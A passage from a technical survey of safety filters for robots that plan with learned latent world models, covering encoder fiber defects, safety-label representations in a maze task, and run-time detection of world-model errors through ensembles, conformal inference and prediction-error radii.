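Both groups reproduced the expert's actions equally well. The typical error in the computed position was 13.9 cm without the readout loss and 0.6 cm with it. Without the loss, the worst errors on the 4 m track were much larger. A typical encoder trained this way could give almost the same latent state to a cart near the centre and a cart about 1.5 m away, although their true safety values are about 1 and 0.25.

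The fiber defect measures these worst cases as the largest drop in true safety between states that share a latent state. Mootz and colleagues estimated it from pairs of visited states with nearly equal latent states, and again by searching along the fibers (sets of states with the same latent state) for less safe states, and kept the larger value. The median was 0.803 without the readout loss and 0.032 with it, and the two groups' values did not overlap. Latent-model error did not separate the two groups. It averaged 0.96 without the readout loss and 1.29 with it, so choosing encoders by low error would, if anything, favour those trained without the readout loss.

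To see what a designer could certify, the researchers built a barrier for each encoder:

φ(z) = 1 − |p̂|/2 − c

Here p̂ is the position computed from the latent state, and c is the smallest constant that stops the barrier from overstating safety at any visited state. A guarantee requires the barrier to stay above the sum of two margins, one for model error and one for the fiber defect. Since the barrier never exceeds 1 − c, the guarantee covers no states if the margins add up to more than 1 − c.

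The plain encoders typically have margins of 0.20 and 0.80, which together fill the whole range even if c is zero. Encoders trained with the readout loss typically have margins of about 0.35 and 0.03, which leave at most 0.62, or a region of up to 1.2 m on either side of the centre. A usable region existed for 29 of the 30 encoders with the readout loss and for none of the 29 plain encoders in the comparison.

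The first of these counts depends on α, the rate at which the barrier may fall, which the researchers set to 4. At α = 1, only three encoders with the readout loss had a usable region, and at α = 8 all 30 did. No plain encoder had a usable region at any value of α they tried.

That zero is partly the result of a cautious calculation. The constant c already covers differences in safety among the visited states, so subtracting the defect as well counts some of the same differences twice. Mootz and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the full margin because they cannot tell from the samples how much safety varies on the rest of each fiber. With a smaller margin, some plain encoders might have had a usable region too. But 14 of the 29 would still have failed, because their barriers did not satisfy the barrier condition on their own latent models.

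The carts behaved almost equally well in both groups. A controller that steered using only the latent state kept the cart on the track with 59 of the 60 encoders. In one run with the remaining encoder, a plain one, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26, the kind of error a large defect allows. The result therefore concerns what a designer can certify, not how the carts behaved. Even the 29 successes are not certificates, because the researchers estimated every margin from samples and did not run a safety filter.

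### A hazard that appears only in the image

The cartpole encoders received the cart's position as an input, so they only had to pass it on. A month later, Mootz and colleagues published a study in which the encoder has to find the hazard in an image. In each episode, a ball rolls through a U-shaped maze with seven free squares, and a stationary block fills one of them, chosen at random. The encoder receives the current and previous camera images along with the ball's position and velocity, so only the images contain information about the block.

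An action consists of five pushes in a row, and the fallback is to brake. The label "hazard" applies to any action that makes the ball touch a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. The label already includes the look-ahead that other filters need a value function for, because the ball can still stop in time after any action labelled safe. A simulator can produce these labels easily by braking after every recorded action. On hardware, each label would require a real attempt to stop, and some attempts would end in a collision. The 3,000 recorded episodes contain 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the actions are hazards.

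### The least a filter must refuse

The fiber defect is of little use with yes-or-no labels. It equals one as soon as a single fiber contains both a safe and a hazardous case, so it can't rank encoders. Besides, no two recorded images produce exactly the same latent state. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and actions into cells, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is a small example:

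| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 19 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20)/100 = 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and must not accept any recorded hazard has to refuse everything in B and C, including 50 safe transitions. It can accept everything in A.

The same count proves the general case. If cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards, a filter that accepts no hazard must reject every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1. The number of safe transitions it rejects is therefore at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells, and a filter that rejects only those cells attains this minimum. Dividing the minimum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap.

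The measure is strict in this example because the single hazard in cell B adds 30 percentage points to the overlap, while a filter allowed to miss one hazard in 20 would need to refuse only 20% of the safe transitions. Overlap also depends on cell size, ranging from 100% with one cell for everything to zero with one transition per cell. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but it does not predict how much a practical filter will refuse, since a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

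The maze study divided 96,000 transitions among 100 groups of latent states and nine groups of actions, or about 107 transitions per cell. The algorithm that formed the groups, k-means, puts nearby points together, which can hide information present on a small scale. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) found in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* that a classifier or probe may be able to accurately read a task-relevant quantity that barely affects distances in the latent space. A high overlap alone therefore does not prove that an encoder has lost information about the hazard.

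### Three ways to use the same labels

Mootz and colleagues built all three designs they distinguish. The first puts a classifier on the planner's fixed latent state, the second adds safety labels to the world model's training loss, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels. The first two use the same encoder architecture, with a latent state of 192 numbers. The separate encoder is smaller, with a latent state of 20 numbers, four of which are the ball's position and velocity.

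For a fair comparison, the same small classifier was trained on each latent state, and its threshold was set by conformal calibration at δ = 0.02.

| | Planner's latent | Labels in world model | Separate encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

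A block hazard is an action that would have been safe without the block. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the one with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two. Adding labels to the world model's training did not reduce refusals. They rose slightly, but the difference is well within the variation between calibration sets.

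With 50 or 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, the separate encoder still had by far the lowest overlap. The jointly trained encoder's small advantage over the planner's latent disappeared with 50 groups and grew somewhat with 200. At a target of δ = 0.002, the separate encoder's filter refused 28% of safe actions, compared with 67% and 64% for the other two, but at δ = 0.2 all three refused about 4%.

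When the same small classifier received the true positions of the ball and the block, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. The true state contains all the information needed, so the classifier must have refused these actions because it had trouble using that information. Part of the separate encoder's advantage may be that it puts the information in a form the classifier can use more easily.

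### The same ball and action with the block elsewhere

A more direct test uses pairs of scenes in which the ball's position, its velocity and the action are identical but the block is in a different square, so the action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. Mootz and colleagues drew 600 such pairs. The camera image shows the difference between the scenes, so if a latent state does not reflect it, the encoder has dropped it.

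| | Planner's latent | Labels in world model | Separate encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both scenes in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Filter decides both correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |

Moving the block barely changed the planner's latent state. The typical distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.001% of the distance between scenes from different pairs. The ratio was about 1% when the world model was trained with labels, and 88% with the separate encoder. The concern about k-means therefore matters little for the planner's latent, where the classifier could not separate any of the pairs either. It may matter more for the latent trained jointly with labels, where moving the block still had a small effect.

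The filter on the planner's latent refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore prevented about 81% of these collisions without usable information about where the block was, but it also refused the same number of safe actions.

This partly explains how a filter that cannot detect the block can stay within a 2% limit on missed hazards overall. Block hazards are also rare. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 hazards involve the block and the other 900 involve only walls. If a filter misses 15 of the block hazards and three of the others, it misses 1.8% of all hazards but 15% of those with the block. Conformal calibration guarantees a limit only on the overall miss rate. To get the same limit for block hazards, a designer would have to identify them as a category in advance, record enough of them and calibrate on them separately.

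Because calibration sets each threshold so that the filter misses about 2% of all hazards, a filter that misses fewer block hazards must miss more wall hazards. In the example, of every 1,000 hazards, the separate encoder's filter would miss about three involving blocks and 18 involving walls, while the filter on the planner's latent would miss about 15 involving blocks and three involving walls.

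### Running the planner with each filter

Mootz and colleagues then let a planner steer the ball to a goal while each filter checked the planner's actions. The planner and its world model were the same for every filter. The first two columns cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal, and the last two cover all 150 episodes.

| Filter | Goal reached | Stopped short, no contact | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
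| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Labels in world model | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached its goal as often as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. This design still had the most collisions in total of the three. The ball hit a wall in nine episodes, compared with one or two when the filter used the planner's latent. The jointly trained encoder would be the best of the three on safety alone, mainly because its filter stopped the ball in most episodes.

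The shift in misses from the block to the walls probably accounts for some of the wall contacts. A ball that keeps moving also meets more hazards than one the filter has stopped, so the filter has more chances to miss one. The comparison is also not quite equal, because in this test the separate encoder used the classifier trained along with it instead of the standard one. On recorded actions, that classifier refused slightly more safe actions (19.4%) and decided fewer of the scene pairs correctly (79%).

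### Why the planner's latent lost the block

The planner uses the world model of Toso and colleagues, which is trained to predict the next latent state and reconstruct the robot's actions. Their theorem's guarantee covers only what actions can move, so it does not cover the block, which no action moves. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) proves that the best possible predictor of an action uses only the part of the state that actions control, provided the recorded actions do not depend on the rest. The random actions in the maze meet this condition. The block does not fit the theory perfectly because it can stop the ball, but this affects only a small fraction of the recorded transitions.

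Training an encoder to predict the next latent state does not ensure that it represents the block either. An encoder that represents a motionless block can predict it perfectly, but one that ignores it does almost as well. According to *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, an encoder can meet the prediction objective even if it discards the robot's pusher and the objects it pushes. Action reconstruction solved the problem in that study because the robot's actions moved those objects.

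Different recordings might have changed the result, as they did for Pendharkar's patch. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) gives an example of a hidden variable that, like the block, stays fixed during an episode, but becomes informative about the actions once the policy reacts to it. Mootz and colleagues did not try recordings of a policy that steers around the block.

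### Why training targets helped the cartpole and not the maze

The two studies seem to have conflicting results on whether to add a safety target when training a shared encoder, but they differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other.

The cartpole encoders received the position directly, and even the plain ones kept it fairly well on average, presumably because the expert's actions depend on it. In the maze, the encoder had to learn to detect the block in 64-by-64-pixel images. The image input can't be the whole explanation, since the separate encoder learned to detect the block from the same images. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) reports that an image-based world model predicts and plans better if a small added network has to output the positions of important objects during training.

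A position is a much more informative target than a yes-or-no label, and the cartpole encoders received an exact position at every time step. In the maze, the figures for accepted hazards imply that block hazards make up at most about 12% of all hazards, and hence about 2% of all recorded actions. An encoder that ignores the block can therefore get nearly all the labels right. The same problem applied to the separate encoder, but it was also trained to predict a braking time, and the jointly trained encoder was not. The study does not show how well the separate encoder would have done without the braking-time target.

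The safety target had a weight of ten in the training loss in the cartpole study and one in the maze study. These weights are not directly comparable because the losses have different units. In the cartpole study, the plain encoders' position error would have contributed about 0.19 to the loss, more than 50 times their error in predicting latent motion, so reducing it would have lowered the loss substantially. There are no comparable figures for the maze study.

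Other work suggests that the balance between losses can matter. *HarmonyDream* (2023) found that the image loss in Dreamer models can dominate the reward loss. *EDELINE* (2025) attributes this to an image containing many values while a reward is a single number. The maze model's prediction loss could similarly dominate its safety-label loss, though the problem would not be exactly the same because the model does not reconstruct images.

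A weight of one can be enough in other systems. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a Dreamer model to predict costs, such as contact with an obstacle, and gave costs, rewards and images the same weight. On five image-based navigation tasks, one version had 94.3% lower costs than earlier world-model methods with similar rewards. When Huang and colleagues removed image reconstruction in one task, the cost no longer fell. This matches the maze result, where the jointly trained encoder had labels but no image reconstruction. Perhaps reconstruction puts information about the obstacles into the latent state, and the labels mainly help the model use it.

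Huang and colleagues also found that weighting unsafe steps more heavily might help, which they suspect is because unsafe steps are rare. But they did not test a version in which training the cost predictor leaves the encoder unchanged, so their results do not show how much the labels contributed to the latent state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* and, for driving, *VLM-SAFE* (2025) also train world models to predict safety violations or costs.

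The jointly trained encoder is a transformer, while the separate one is a convolutional network, which often learns more easily from small sets of images. When Tabbara and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch to recognise failures, it was noticeably less accurate than a convolutional network trained with a world model and no safety labels. The problem in the maze may therefore have come from using a transformer rather than from sharing one encoder between planning and safety.

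*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the encoder architecture, predictor and data the same while changing the training objective. In the paper's tasks, LeWorldModel barely distinguished dangerous states, such as tipped cups, from safe ones, scoring between 0.39 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Models with two other common safeguards against collapse also mixed tipped and upright cups, so the training objective can evidently cause the problem without any change in architecture.

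The cartpole study has 30 pairs of training runs. In the maze study, the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder were each trained once, and the separate encoder was trained three times. All three were trained on an earlier version of the labels that did not count contacts during the pushes, which affected them all, but not necessarily equally. The separate encoder's advantage is too large to be plausibly explained by chance in one run, but a second run of joint training could have kept more information about the block. The most informative next step would be to train the convolutional network jointly and the transformer on labels alone, each with several loss weights.

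### Predicting the number of steps to danger

A separate safety representation can also help a robot that has no world model. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained a network to predict how many steps remain until the next unsafe state. The network outputs a probability for each range of steps, and the robot's policy receives these probabilities along with its usual inputs. The training labels come from counting back from each violation in the robot's own experience.

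In a simulated navigation task, training with safety labels helped most with camera images. The average reward rose from 6.5 to 11.6 with a laser scanner and from 2.5 to 8.1 with colour images. Unsafe steps per 100 fell from 1.61 to 1.49 with the scanner and from 2.0 to 1.7 with images. Mani and colleagues report larger reductions, 20% with the scanner and 30% with images, but these appear to count only unsafe steps above the permitted rate of one per 100. The results with images varied widely between runs.

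Replacing the distribution over steps with a single number for the risk of failure under the current policy did not help. This supports the idea that a network learns more from a detailed target than from a yes-or-no label, though the policy-learning algorithm here already had a similar estimate of risk.

Counting the steps to an unsafe state has a weakness that the maze labels avoid. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single track that leads to an unsafe state. A robot at the start of the track can no longer avoid that state, but the network rates its position as safe because the danger is many steps away. A label that records whether the fallback still works would mark the position as unsafe, provided the fallback runs long enough to reach the unsafe state.

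## Tests of filters that detect world-model errors at run time

When training leaves a safety-relevant quantity out of the latent state, prediction errors during operation may still signal the problem. Researchers have built filters that use three such signals: disagreement among several predictors, errors in the learned safety value, and the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder then produces from the sensors.

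### Disagreement among predictors

A world model can make a plausible but false prediction when an action leads to a state outside the training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car. When the car enters a failure region missing from the training data, the model predicts that it jumps to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions will rate driving into the region as safe.

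Their filter, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of networks that all predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. They come to agree where data are plentiful, and nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Each network outputs a Gaussian distribution, and their disagreement is

u = H(average of the distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

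where H is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The subtraction removes any spread that the networks agree on. For two one-dimensional predictions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the formula becomes

u = log( 2 / (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²)) )

This is 0 when the means coincide, however large σ is, and 0.38 when they are 2σ apart.

If one cart in twenty in the recordings has a weak brake, all the networks can learn the same wide spread of stopping distances, so u stays near zero. Seo and colleagues want this, because otherwise the filter would react to ordinary randomness. They count partial observability as one source of that randomness. The ensemble therefore responds to unfamiliar situations, but not to familiar ones whose outcome depends on something hidden.

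A transition counts as unfamiliar if u exceeds a threshold ε, which Seo and colleagues calibrate on held-out recordings. For each recording, they find the value of u that only a small share of its steps exceed. They then set ε so that, with at least a chosen probability, this value will be below ε in a new recording of the same kind. This calibration limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it can't guarantee that u will exceed ε in unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain no examples of them.

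The margin function becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

with κ a positive constant. Unfamiliar transitions now count as failures, and the reachability calculation produces a fallback policy that steers away from them in advance.

In one test, no training recording entered the region that the car had to avoid. The resulting value function still classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones correctly. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states classified correctly to 43%. A detector that measured how unusual the predicted latent state was, but ignored the action that led to it, recognised 56% of unsafe states. It missed the others because the model's false predictions resemble familiar latent states.

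A harder test required a simulated arm to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. These are the results from 1,000 starting arrangements:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished | Actions filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Ensemble, plain variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
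| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter. Using the plain variance of the ensemble's predictions prevented slightly more failures but left the task unfinished in over a quarter of the runs.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm with a Jenga tower. They trained the world model and the safety filters on 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure, and then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary latent filter.

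### Agreement on a wrong prediction

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even where u is low. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that this happens systematically in long predictions. They trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated tasks and had them predict 50 steps ahead without new images. They then used a decoder to convert the latent states into body positions and compared these with the simulator's positions for the same actions.

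When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, the ensemble's disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the error in the positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that the predicted latent states drift towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree even though the real robot would be somewhere else. Their pictures of this drift are only qualitative evidence, but the mismatch between disagreement and error appeared in both types of Dreamer model they tested.

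This drift is less damaging for UNISafe than it might seem, because a safety value is the lowest margin along a trajectory, so one early step with u above ε makes it negative. The drift does more harm if the first step already looks familiar.

*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* describes a driving model whose encoded latent states contain information about obstacles that its predictions lose. Disagreement within the ensemble detected obstacles barely better than guessing, scoring 0.52 where guessing scores 0.5. The planner avoided none of the obstacles when it was not given their true coordinates.

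### Errors in the safety value

A filter can also check its own safety estimates against what happens next. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes such a filter, called ACoFi. Before an action, the critic estimates its safety value Q. After the next observation, the filter computes the critic's training target R, using the latent state encoded from that observation in place of a predicted one. The score is max{Q − R, 0}, which is positive only when the critic overestimated safety. If Q was 0.5 and R is 0.2, the score is 0.3. The filter keeps all past scores and adds a high quantile q of them to the value that the next nominal action must reach.

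The fixed thresholds in the rice-pouring experiment relied on exchangeability, which successive steps of one run don't satisfy. ACoFi instead uses *adaptive conformal inference*, a method that adjusts the quantile after every step. The filter takes q as the (1 − αₜ) quantile of the scores and updates αₜ by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded q (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which raises q, and every other step increases αₜ by 0.01. The two balance at one miss in five steps. If misses are more frequent, αₜ eventually reaches zero. The filter then sets q to infinity, which makes another miss impossible until αₜ has recovered.

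Because αₜ can't drift far in either direction, the share of misses over T steps stays close to α. The standard theorem for this method puts the difference at no more than

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT)

which is 17/T for these settings and a starting value α₁ of 0.2. This holds whatever the data look like. However, 17/T is still 0.17 after 100 steps, so the guarantee says little about short tasks.

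Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed and steering were exact in training but varied randomly in the test. Out of about 600 steps per run, the learned safety value fell below its threshold on an average of 17.8 without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed-threshold filter and 2.4 with ACoFi. In the harder CarGoal task, with α set to 0.1, the value was negative on 287 of 1,000 steps without a filter, 140 with the fixed-threshold filter and 20 with ACoFi. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed-threshold filter and 0.8 with ACoFi.

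These figures count low outputs of the learned value function, not collisions. If the function wrongly rates a state as safe, both the filter and the evaluation count it as safe. Training also used the true distance to the nearest obstacle as the margin, a measurement that a robot with only a camera would not have.

### Errors in the latent state

Cao and Bansal, in *When World Models Lie*, measure the world model's error directly. Their filter repeats these steps:

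1. Encode the new observation as z and compute its distance from the earlier prediction, e = ‖z − ẑ‖.
2. Turn the errors recorded so far into a radius q by adaptive conformal inference.
3. Predict the latent state ẑ′ that would follow the nominal action.
4. Search all latent states within the radius of ẑ′ for the lowest safety value, and use the fallback policy if that value is at or below the switching threshold.

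In symbols, the filter replaces V(ẑ′) by

V̄(ẑ′) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ′‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

If V changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, a radius of 0.1 can lower a value of 0.3 to 0.1 at worst, while a radius of 0.2 could lower it to −0.1. The cap q_max, which comes from held-out recordings, keeps the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing physical. The filter is most cautious at the start of a run because it has not yet recorded any errors and so uses the full q_max.

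The three signals differed in a test with a simulated car. Cao and Bansal trained a Dreamer model on 1,500 recordings at normal speed, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car entered the zone at step 10.

The ensemble's disagreement barely changed and remained below UNISafe's threshold until the collision. This is expected because the car's positions, headings and steering commands were all familiar, and the recordings led every network to make the same error about its speed. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. ACoFi's critic and target both depended on a value function trained in the wrong model, and this function rated the car as increasingly safe.

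The distance between predicted and encoded latent states rose sharply because each image showed the car further along than predicted. The search radius grew, V̄ fell, and the fallback steered the car clear of the obstacle. The car crashed when it used any of the other filters. This is one illustrative scenario, so it shows how the other signals can fail but not how often they do.

### A vase and a tomato

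The same study compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. A run counted as a failure if the vase fell, and as incomplete if the vase stayed upright but the arm didn't finish the task. The researchers first tested the filters with only the model's natural errors, then created larger ones by changing the model's time step or giving it images that were two or four frames old.

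With natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. With the larger errors, it had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter, though more runs were incomplete than with natural errors. UNISafe had the fewest failures here, but the arm often stalled because the filter kept classifying its situation as unfamiliar. After an intervention, the nominal policy also had to continue from positions its training had not covered, which helps explain the incomplete runs.

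In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded throws with each of four filters and counted how many failures the filter prevented and how many successes it preserved. They tested each filter on 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

All four filters prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, ACoFi and the ordinary filter prevented few, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the images were ten frames old, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. Searching for the lowest value raised the total computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, within the 67 milliseconds available.

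Replays are an easier test in that the recorded actions continue whatever the filter does, so the arm can't get stuck the way it did with UNISafe in the simulation.

### What the coverage theorem promises

Cao and Bansal prove that, with probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps on which the error exceeds the search radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT)

The second term is the share of steps on which calibration allows an error larger than q_max. In the tomato experiment, α is 0.2, and α_traj and α_cal are both 0.25. With these values, the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius on 45% of steps in an arbitrarily long run and on 62% in a run of 100 steps. These bounds hold with a probability of only 75%. The filter may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

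The theorem also limits only how often errors are too large, not when they occur or by how much they exceed the limit, so the large errors could all occur in the last second before a failure.

Even if every encoded latent state lay within the radius, the robot could still fail, because V comes from the same world model. In the slippery zone, the search allows for the car being further ahead at the next step, but V is still based on normal speed after that. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter's recovery actions may invalidate the calibration if the calibration recordings contain no similar actions.

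Dreamer's encoder receives the predicted latent state along with the image, and training penalises differences between the encoded and predicted states. The encoded state is therefore not an independent measurement of the prediction's accuracy. If the encoder gives the prediction too much weight, the error will look smaller than it is.

A large prediction error can also come from a broken sensor. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) uses a world model's surprise at new inputs to reject noisy ones, which largely preserved performance in simulated driving and navigation with faulty sensors. On a slippery floor, though, rejecting a surprising image would remove the evidence that the car is moving too fast. A filter needs information from another source, such as a second sensor, to determine whether the image or the prediction is wrong.

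### Hallucination and missing data

Researchers who build models that generate video call a plausible but false prediction a *hallucination*. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated control tasks and identified three types:

- **Perceptual:** the encoder and decoder already misrepresent the present image. For example, they may reproduce an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one.
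- **Action-marginalised:** the prediction hardly depends on the action.
- **Scene-diverging:** the predicted sequence contains an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play.

Three warning signals need no labels or extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, re-encodes the image and measures how much the latent state has changed. The second measures how much the prediction shifts between the later denoising steps. The third compares predictions from different random seeds. After correction for the amount of motion in a scene, each signal's correlation with prediction quality had an absolute value of about 0.8 on 9,000 held-out sequences.

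Hansen and Wang attribute hallucinations mainly to gaps in the training data. Giving each task equal weight in training, instead of each frame, improved all three signals. For ten new tasks, they used the first signal to choose which actions to record. With 50 of these recordings per task, a planner's average score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.36 for expert recordings. With 50 recordings of random actions instead, the score was 0.23, lower than before any recordings were added.

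Their explanation fits UNISafe's unfamiliar failures better than it fits hidden variables. Coasting never reveals a cart's brake strength, and Hansen and Wang leave partial observability and real robot data as open questions. An encoder that ignores the block in Mootz and colleagues' maze would probably also pass the decode-and-encode test. The decoder would produce an image of the maze without the block, and encoding that image would return nearly the same latent state.

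*MEND* (2026) locates suspicious patches within a predicted latent state and corrects only those. Its standard for judging predictions is the environment's true behaviour given the current latent state and action. If the latent state doesn't encode brake strength, stopping in time and hitting the wall are both possible, so by this standard a model that always predicts a safe stop may not be hallucinating.

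### Planning with error bounds fixed in advance

A planner can also allow for the world model's errors from the start, instead of having its actions corrected by a filter like those above. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Pixels to Proofs* with a model based on LeWorldModel. They add the differences between successive encoded images to the latent state so that it can represent speed. In a reaching task without safety constraints, the planner succeeded in 83.5% of trials with this latent state, and in 1% with a predictor that read a two-frame history instead.

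A network estimates the shape of the likely prediction error for each latent state and action, and conformal calibration on held-out recordings sets the size of the error region. A plan with T steps and an allowed failure probability of δ allows δ/T per step. For a ten-step plan and δ = 0.1, this is 1% per step, which requires at least 99 calibration transitions. The planner computes a *tube*, the set of latent states that the robot could reach at each step given these errors, and looks for a plan whose whole tube satisfies the constraints. It also plans how the robot will correct deviations, which keeps the tube from widening too quickly.

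Nath and colleagues ran about 35 trials per simulated task. The arm had to keep a joint angle within limits (Reacher), keep its gripper below 9 cm (Cube) or move a rope around an obstacle (Rope). The table shows the share of trials without a violation:

| Method | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No constraints | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| Latent reachability filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Constraints without tubes | 100% | 31% | 69% |
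| Constraints with tubes | 100% | 94% | 100% |

With tubes, the rope also reached its goal in 89% of trials. The last two rows are the most informative to compare because they differ only in whether the planner allows for model error. The reachability filter did worse on Rope than no filter, which suggests a badly trained value function rather than a general weakness of such filters. The researchers also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but without the safety constraints.

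They prove that the latent state stays in its tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on the average number of misses, but it requires errors during operation to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. A newly slippery floor would break this assumption, and unlike Cao and Bansal's radius, the fixed bounds would not adapt.

The constraint classifier reads only the encoding of the current image, not the differences between images. It could therefore enforce a height limit but not a speed limit, even though the latent state represents speed.

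### Hidden variables and the traces they leave

Slipperiness was hidden from the car's camera, but its effect on the car's position was not. The prediction error depends on two latent states, so a hidden variable can affect it only by changing at least one of them. If the encoder's output and the prediction are both the same whatever the variable's value, so is the error. The following table applies this to examples from earlier sections:

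| Hidden variable | Trace before failure | What could detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slippery floor, absent from training | Unexpected motion | Prediction error |
| New type of sweet bag | Different appearance or motion | Ensemble disagreement or prediction error |
| Spatula friction, varied in training | Egg slides unusually fast or slowly | Prediction error, perhaps too late |
| Brake strength of a coasting cart | None until the brake is used | Prediction error after a brake test |
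| Rice in an opaque bottle | Weight, but nothing in the images | Touch sensor |
| Block that the encoder ignores | Visible in the image only | Comparison with the camera image |
| Growing variable that affects no sensor | None | Nothing |

The ensemble helps with the new bag only if the encoder distinguishes it from familiar bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspected that their encoder did not distinguish the M&M's. Prediction error could still reveal the bag's stiffness once the arm began to lift it, but a hard pull may make a spill unavoidable within a few frames.

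Variation in the training data can make a hidden variable harder to detect. If the calibration recordings include both slippery and sticky spatulas, large errors are normal and a slippery spatula doesn't stand out. The larger error bound instead makes the filter more cautious with every spatula, like the robust filter of Seo and Bajcsy, which doesn't identify the friction either.

The ignored block causes no error in the latent state until the ball hits it. A decoder could expose the omission by reconstructing the camera image, because the block would be missing from the reconstruction. The filter would have to compare that reconstruction with the real image, not just with the model's own prediction. A small block changes few pixels, so ordinary reconstruction errors might hide the omission.

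Mootz and colleagues proved that no monitor can distinguish a safe run from an unsafe one if it receives identical readings in both, so nothing can detect the variable in the last row. The robot can, however, get evidence of brake strength by tapping the brake early. A weak brake slows the cart less than a model trained on good brakes predicts, and that error gives a warning. UNISafe, ACoFi, and Cao and Bansal's filter never trigger such a test. Hansen and Wang's data collection method selects actions whose results the model is likely to get wrong, but it runs in simulators, where a collision causes no damage.
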